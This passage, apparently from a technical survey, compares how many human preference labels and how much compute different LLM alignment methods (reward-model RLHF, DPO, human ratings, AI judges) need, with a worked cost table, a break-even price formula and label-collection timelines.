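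Choosing which comparisons to label for a separate reward model has reduced the number of labels needed somewhat more. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports needing 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets, but it measured the preference model, not a policy trained with it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) used an uncertainty-aware reward model to guide online training and also reported needing fewer labels than its baselines.

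These savings can't be compared directly with Asghari and colleagues' factor of ten. Their baseline used labels on the starting model's outputs, so the factor combines the benefit of fresh labels with the benefit of choosing informative pairs. Muldrew and colleagues and the ActiveDPO team compared their selection rules with random selection from the current policy's outputs, so their baselines already had fresh labels.

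### A cost example

Published prices for a human comparison vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building a large preference dataset, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, with each taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.50 to $1.00 for a human label and $0.001 to $0.01 for an AI label.

Suppose a developer wants the quality that online RLHF reaches with 20,000 comparisons. The policy generates 32 responses per label, or 640,000 in total. Each response costs 1.4 cents if it takes 28 seconds of GPU time, as in Stiennon and colleagues' larger run, and a GPU costs $1.75 an hour, the price *Balancing the Budget* gives.

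Training the reward model costs almost nothing by comparison. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, so training on 20,000 comparisons of two responses would cost about $7.

Nobody has measured how many comparisons DPO would need to reach the same quality. The table assumes twice as many, with two responses generated for each comparison. It also assumes that direct human ratings cost as much as comparisons and that people rate every response.

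| Arrangement | Human labels | Training the reward model | Generating responses and updating the policy | Total at $0.10 per label | Total at $0.70 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 20,000 | $7 | $8,700 | $10,700 | $22,700 |
| DPO | 40,000 | none | $1,100 | $5,100 | $29,100 |
| Human ratings as reward | 640,000 | none | $8,700 | $72,700 | $456,700 |
| AI judge | 0 | none | $8,700 | $9,400 to $15,100 | $9,400 to $15,100 |

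DPO is cheaper when labels cost $0.10 and the reward model is cheaper when they cost $0.70. If DPO needs $k$ times as many labels and each response costs $c$, the price at which the cheaper option switches is

$$p^* = \frac{(32 - 2k)\,c}{k - 1}$$

For $k = 2$, this is $0.38. It rises to $0.79 if DPO needs only 1.5 times as many labels and falls to about $0.02 if DPO needs ten times as many. If DPO needs no more labels than the reward model, it is cheaper at any price.

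The estimate of computing costs is probably too high, because it uses the speed of a 2020 training run. If generating a response cost a tenth as much, the switching price for $k = 2$ would be $0.04, below any of the published prices for human labels. But an extra $10,000 of staff time for engineering the reward model and reinforcement learning would raise the switching price by $0.50.

The AI judge's cost doesn't depend on the price of human labels, but the table assumes the judge's standard is good enough. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) found that $200 to $400 of synthetic comparisons was enough for high win rates, while human comparisons needed about 100 times that budget to match them on helpfulness.

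Labels also take time to collect. The Skywork team collected 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, 20,000 labels would take 7 to 10 weeks and DPO's 40,000 would take 13 to 20. A larger team of raters could work faster, but in online RLHF each batch would still have to be labeled before the next could be chosen.
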